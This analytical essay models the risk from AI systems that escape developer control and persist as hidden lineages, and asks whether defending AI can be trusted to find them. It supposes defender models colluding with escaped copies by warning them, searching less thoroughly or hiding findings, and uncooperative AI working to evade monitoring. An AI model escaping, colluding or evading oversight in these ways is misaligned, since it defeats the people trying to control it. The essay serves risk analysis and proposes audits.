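Even if the defenders get the best available model, it may be another copy of the one that escaped. Whatever led the first copy to escape could lead the second to search less thoroughly than it could, keep quiet about what it found or warn the first. The similarity helps in the search for software flaws, but it also means that one mistake in training can affect the alignment of both copies.

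Using many AIs provides little protection if they share the same faults. If three AIs check each other's work and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of letting a lineage go, all three will do so about once in 8,000 cases. But if a shared fault makes them all fail in the same 5 per cent of cases, the second and third checks add nothing.

An escape would be evidence of such a fault. Suppose people think a family of models has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously misaligned. If it is, the chance that one of its models escapes within a year is 50 per cent, and if it is not, the chance that one gets out through theft or an accident is 1 per cent. Once a model has escaped, the chance that the family is misaligned rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. The developer would therefore have good reason, as soon as the model escaped, to distrust the AI best suited to finding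 it.

It could turn to another company's model or to an older one with a longer record, but either would probably be less capable. If capability doubles every six months, the lineage would have a starting ratio of 1.4 against a rival's model three months behind the escaped AI, and 2 against a six-month-old model. A rival's model may also not be very different, because the leading companies use much of the same public text, reward their models for passing similar tests and copy each other's methods. Developers have also found it harder to oversee their newest models, so they might not know whether a replacement was any safer.

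Amodei is more hopeful and expects that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. This is plausible if careless developers produce the escaped AI and careful ones produce the defenders. His view is less reassuring if the AI escapes from a careful company.

### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

Faults could also pass from one generation of AI to the next, because AI now does much of the work of building new AI. EleutherAI, a research group known for its openly published language models, introduces a mathematical model of this process in *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* The model does not cover escapes or defenders, but it is relevant to whether the AI that developers supply in future will be trustworthy.

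The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into two pools. *Cooperative* work helps people oversee and correct the next generation. *Uncooperative* work makes this harder and tends to produce successors that do the same. EleutherAI counts by task, so a model that behaves badly in 5 per cent of its tasks belongs partly to both pools. Human work is a third input, which matters less and less as the amount of AI work grows. Besides the sizes of the pools, the main quantities are:

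- **leakage**, the share of cooperative work that produces uncooperative AI by accident;
- **self-propagation**, how well uncooperative AI reproduces its traits compared with cooperative AI;
- **monitoring**, the accumulated stock of problems that people and cooperative AI have documented, some of which they have also fixed;
- **evasion**, the accumulated stock of ways for problems to go unseen, which grows as AI systems become more complex and as uncooperative AI works on hiding.

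Monitoring and evasion together determine what fraction of the uncooperative work developers have a fix for. In the central version, both kinds of AI reproduce equally well. EleutherAI justifies this partly with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, since each pool could copy the other's methods.

A stripped-down version shows how the shares settle. Let *u* be the uncooperative share, *L* the leakage and *f* the fraction with a fix, and suppose human work has become negligible. New uncooperative work comes from leakage and from the uncooperative pool itself, and fixes stop a fraction *f* of both. Its share of all new work is therefore

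(1 − *f*) × [*L*(1 − *u*) + *u*]

The share stops changing when this equals *u*, which happens when

*u* / (1 − *u*) = *L*(1 − *f*) / *f*

With a leakage of 6 per cent, roughly EleutherAI's estimate, and fixes for 20 per cent of the problems, *u* settles at 19 per cent. Halving the leakage lowers *u* to 11 per cent. *u* can end up much larger than the leakage because the problems that the fixes miss go on to produce more of the same.

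The full model adds a second feedback. As the uncooperative pool grows, it produces more evasion, which reduces the fraction that developers can fix. On EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5 per cent and settles at about 25 per cent. EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats 10 per cent as the line for high risk, and the share passes it roughly 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much as people do to building AI. If leakage is half the central estimate, the final share is just under 10 per cent. About three times as much monitoring, or fixes six times as fast, would also bring it below that line. Faster fixes alone cannot get it much below 8 per cent, because developers cannot fix problems they have not noticed.

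The model's forecast is very uncertain. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain quantities at random many times, 35 per cent of the resulting futures ended well. Its estimates for leakage, self-propagation and the advantage of evasion over monitoring rest on weak evidence, and the model holds them constant over time. The model also treats all misbehaviour that developers observe today as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI admits is not yet true. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5 per cent. The outcome could also be worse than the model predicts, because it treats the pool as uniform, and a few traits that spread unusually well could come to dominate. The model also assumes that fixes never hit cooperative work by mistake and that policy does not change when the problem becomes obvious.

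If a figure of 25 per cent uncooperative work is taken at face value, the defenders would still have three quarters of their strength. If their strength doubles every six months, that loss amounts to about two and a half months of progress. Even if the uncooperative quarter cancelled out another quarter, the loss would be six months. Losses of this size would rarely decide the race. Betrayal at one important point could do far more harm, for instance if a single agent on the search team told the lineage which of its machines the defenders had found. The danger therefore also depends on whether the uncooperative tasks are scattered at random or concentrated in work involving escaped AI, and a single percentage doesn't show which.

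The central result also counts against the idea that defenders gain an advantage over time. If the uncooperative share rises as AI takes over more of the work, an AI that escapes later will face defenders that are more capable but less reliable. A good record would not rule this out, because when AI and people contribute equally, a rate of observed misbehaviour no higher than today's raises the chance of a good outcome in the model from 35 to only 60 per cent.

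EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and the conditions they worked in, and testing them again with each new generation of auditing tools. If the new tools keep finding faults that earlier audits missed, today's audits are probably missing many too. Developers can start to trust the older models if new tools stop finding new faults. This testing could also identify an older model safe enough to use against an escaped lineage, and show how much capability the defenders would give up by relying on it.

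To test for shared faults, researchers could put models from several companies through the same 1,000 situations in which an AI might be tempted to help another AI that has escaped. If two models each misbehaved in 50 situations, and their faults were unrelated, both would misbehave in the same two or three. If both misbehaved in the same 30, adding the second model would give little extra protection. Each model should also have to track down a harmless copy of itself on a closed network, and then a copy of a competitor's model. A model that reported its own copies less often than other models did would be a poor choice for pursuing them.

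## What a rising threshold does to total risk over many escapes

Suppose defensive AI keeps improving, and the catastrophe threshold rises fast enough to make each escape less dangerous than the one before. There could still be many escapes, and many small risks can add up to a large one.

The same problem arises with nuclear weapons. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Nuclear War*, compared deterrence to Russian roulette. With 600 chambers instead of six, a player can expect to live a hundred times as long, but anyone who plays every day still gets shot eventually. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* quotes a more hopeful calculation by Richard Garwin, designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the chance that it ever happens is only about 5 per cent.

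### When small risks add up to certainty

Let *p*₁ be the chance that the first escape leads to a catastrophe, *p*₂ the chance for the second, and so on. Each is below 1, and for now they are independent. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

This stays above some fixed positive number, however long the series of escapes, only if the *p*s have a finite sum, meaning their running total never passes some fixed limit. For example, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never passes 2.

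A finite sum is enough because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the sum is finite, then after some point the remaining risks add up to less than 50 per cent, so the chance of surviving all the escapes after that point is better than even. Only a limited number of escapes come before it, and each of those is survivable too.

If the sum of the risks has no limit, the escapes can be divided into an endless series of batches, each with risks that add up to at least 100 per cent. The chance of surviving a batch of a hundred escapes at 1 per cent each is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 37 per cent. For a batch of two escapes at 50 per cent each, it is 25 per cent. However the risk is divided within a batch, the chance of surviving it is never much more than 37 per cent. The chance of surviving every batch so far is therefore at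 most 14 per cent after two batches and 5 per cent after three, and it approaches zero as the batches continue.

The table shows the total chance of a catastrophe in three cases that all start at 2 per cent.

| Number of escapes | Risk halves with each escape | Risk of the *n*th escape is 2%/*n* | Risk stays at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 8.6% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 14% | almost 100% |
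| 1,000,000 | 3.9% | 25% | almost 100% |

When the risk halves with each escape, the sum is 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which never passes 4 per cent. When the *n*th escape has a risk of 2%/*n*, the sum has no limit. The third and fourth escapes together add at least 1 percentage point, because 2/3 + 2/4 is more than 1, and so do the next four, the next eight and so on. Catastrophe is therefore certain if escapes continue forever, though it would take about 600 trillion escapes to make it more likely than not.

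Over any realistic number of escapes, the size of the sum is therefore a better guide to the danger than whether it is finite. If the risks are 60, 30 and 15 per cent and keep halving with each escape forever, their sum is finite, but the chance of catastrophe is still about 80 per cent.

The risk from each escape may also stop falling. Suppose it halves each time until it reaches 1 in 1,000 and then stays there, because one route to a catastrophe has a fixed threshold. The total risk would then be about 8 per cent over fifty escapes and 64 per cent over a thousand.

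### More escapes every year

Escapes may become more frequent as more people run capable AI. Suppose one AI escapes in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, while the risk of each halves every year:

| Year | Escapes | Risk of each | Sum for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 512 | 0.004% | 2% |

The yearly risk stays at about 2 per cent because the number of escapes doubles every year, even though a single escape in the tenth year is 512 times less dangerous than the first. The total risk reaches 18 per cent after ten years and would reach 63 per cent after fifty. The risk of each successive escape is close to that in the 2%/*n* case, where the total rises towards certainty very slowly as escapes accumulate. The total rises much faster over time here because each year brings twice as many escapes as the last.

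Nothing could double for fifty years, but over shorter periods, multiplying the yearly growth in escapes by the yearly change in the risk from each one gives the change in yearly risk. If escapes grow by half each year while the risk from each one halves, the yearly risk falls by a quarter each year and the total risk never passes 8 per cent. If escapes triple each year while the risk from each one halves, the yearly risk rises by half each year and the total risk reaches about 90 per cent within ten years.

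A falling average can also be misleading, because the total risk can rise at the same time. Suppose one leading model escapes every year with a 2 per cent risk, and after a few years people also lose control of fifteen old open-weight models a year, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000. The average risk per escape drops from 2 per cent to 0.13 per cent, but the yearly total rises slightly, from 2 per cent to about 2.15 per cent. Anyone tracking whether escapes are becoming less dangerous should therefore add up the risks rather than average them.

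### Hidden lineages and shared failures

Escapes are unlikely to be independent, which can raise or lower the total risk. If fifty escapes each had a 2 per cent risk, and all of them depended on whether the same weakness existed, they would succeed or fail together. The total risk would then be 2 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if they were independent. The total risk cannot exceed the sum of the separate risks, however the escapes are connected.

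But people would probably estimate those risks while the defenders were ahead. A lineage that fails to cause a catastrophe in its first year may still be running, and it could become more likely to cause one later. Suppose ten hidden lineages have survived from earlier escapes. The defenders' capability doubles every six months, and the catastrophe threshold is 80 per cent of that capability. The lineages stay at half the defenders' capability by downloading open-weight models, so none of them can do much harm. If the defenders then stop improving but the open-weight models keep improving at the same rate, all ten lineages reach the threshold about four months later.

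If each hidden lineage then had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40 per cent. Suppose also that such a stall, perhaps caused by a badly designed pause, has a 1 in 20 chance of happening in any year. The hidden lineages would then add about 2 percentage points of risk a year for as long as they survived, even if nothing else ever escaped. A calculation that only gave each escape a falling risk would omit this risk.

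A leak could have the same effect as a stall. In the online scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off from *AI 2027*, about 100,000 copies of rogue AI are running by November 2026. A much stronger model then leaks and quickly replaces most of them. Defenders concentrate on the 3 per cent of rogue AIs with destructive goals, but others keep joining that group. Nobody has reported a population like this, so the forecast was at least too early. The scenario still shows why a lineage that looks harmless may be worth removing.

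Nobody knows how many lineages a search would miss. Ecologists have measured something similar for invasive species. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* (Vander Zanden, Gorsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that official records showed at least one of six invaders in about 8 per cent of Wisconsin's lakes, while a survey of 458 lakes, chosen at random within several categories, found at least one in 39 per cent. Most invaders were rare where they lived, but a rare population can multiply suddenly when conditions change. Records of escaped AI could be even less complete, because an AI might try to avoid detection. Cloud companies could run a similar survey by inspecting randomly chosen servers, with their customers' agreement, and comparing the results with what ordinary monitoring had found.

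Adding more searchers may not help much if they use similar AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Copies of a single model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

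Software shows the same pattern. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. None of these studies tested a search for escaped AI, but they suggest that defenders with similar models would tend to overlook the same lineages. The lineages still at large would be mostly those that the models could not detect. For the same reason, a new detection method might expose many of them at once.

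Escapes may also come in clusters, as the 2026 breakouts at four developers in the OECD report did. In two of the cases in Simonnet's *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, a company had left internet access open. The forum post *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* suggests a more speculative cause, in which a major news event could put most copies of a model in a new situation at once, and many might discover that they were willing to seize power.

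If the risk falls because defenders learn from each escape, escapes that happen close together carry a higher total risk. In the halving case, the first five escapes carry a total risk of 3.8 per cent. If all five happened in the same week, before defenders had learned anything, each would carry the full 2 per cent and the total would be 9.6 per cent.

### Whether faster progress lowers the total

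Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use the same finite-sum condition to argue that faster technological progress often makes civilisation safer in the long run. They add up risk over time instead of over escapes, and count only catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently ruin human welfare. If existing technology is dangerous, stopping progress makes the danger permanent, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Progress may raise the risk for a while, but if more advanced technology will eventually be safe enough, faster progress shortens each dangerous stage.

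This fits hidden lineages fairly well. Suppose they pose a 2 per cent risk every year until defenders are good enough to find nearly all of them. The total risk is 33 per cent if that takes 20 years and 18 per cent if it takes 10.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish "state risk", the danger of remaining at some level of technology, from "transition risk", the danger of developing something new. New escapes are mostly a transition risk, because each new generation of AI brings new chances of escape. If 20 more generations each carry a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophic escape, the total risk is 18 per cent whether they arrive over 20 years or over 5. If the faster schedule leaves so little time for testing and repairs that the risk per generation doubles, the total rises to 33 per cent.

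In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, goes further and claims that slowing down usually raises the danger. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, faster growth increases transition risk when simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than sequential ones. It seems quite likely that simultaneous escapes would be more dangerous, since the same investigators would have to deal with all of them.

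The argument also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology can speed up. The yearly risk is the level of technology divided by roughly the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows as the square root of time, the yearly risks have a finite sum. If it grows somewhat faster than in proportion to time, the sum is infinite and survival becomes impossible. A similar problem would arise if the AI industry doubled its pace while power companies and hospitals kept installing patches at the old rate.

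If there are hidden lineages, the risk depends partly on how many AIs escaped in the past. The paper's main model also assumes that the risk depends only on current technology and policy, so a sudden advance is like a jump forward in time. That fails here, because defenders who made ten years of progress in one year would have better tools but only one year to search.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second reason to favour growth is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. They assume governments respond well, and warn that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. Even with good policy, the gain may be modest. In their illustrative simulation, the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points.

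### Early escapes or lasting defence

How much to spend on stopping the next escape, and how much on defences that help against all later ones, depends on how quickly the risk falls. The table compares preventing the first of 50 escapes with halving the risk of every one:

| Risk per escape | Total with no action | First escape prevented | Every risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
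| 2%/*n* | 8.6% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Stays at 2% | 64% | 63% | 39% |

When the risk falls quickly, the first escape accounts for half the total risk, so preventing it does as much good as halving all fifty risks. A defence that took ten escapes to build would then be almost useless, because nearly all the danger would have passed. If the risk instead stays at 2 per cent per escape, preventing one escape hardly changes the total risk, but the same defence would still cut it from 64 to 45 per cent.

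The middle column assumes that the risk falls over time as defenders patch software and install better equipment. If it falls only because defenders gain experience from real escapes, preventing the first escape would leave them equally unprepared for the next, and the 2 per cent risk would move to a later date. Exercises with harmless test agents would then be especially valuable, since they could provide the experience without the danger.

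*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines a related choice, in which faster science starts a dangerous period a year earlier but also permanently lowers the yearly risk. For defence, adding up the remaining risks gives a rough test of whether a long-term project is worthwhile. Suppose that moving staff to the project adds 2 percentage points of risk now. If the remaining risks add up to 100 per cent, as in the constant case, the project must cut each of them by more than a fiftieth to be worthwhile. If they add up to only 4 per cent, it must cut each of them by more than half.

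Halving a constant risk only delays disaster, as Hellman argued about nuclear arsenals. A hundred escapes with a 1 per cent risk each are about as dangerous as fifty with a 2 per cent risk each. To limit the total risk over a long series, defences have to keep improving faster than escapes multiply, or the escapes have to stop.

Searching for surviving lineages helps whether the risk of new escapes is rising or falling. In the stall example, reducing the hidden lineages from ten to five before the defenders' progress stopped would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 40 to 23 per cent. The best time to search is while the defenders are well ahead, but a search is hardest to justify then because the lineages are doing the least harm.
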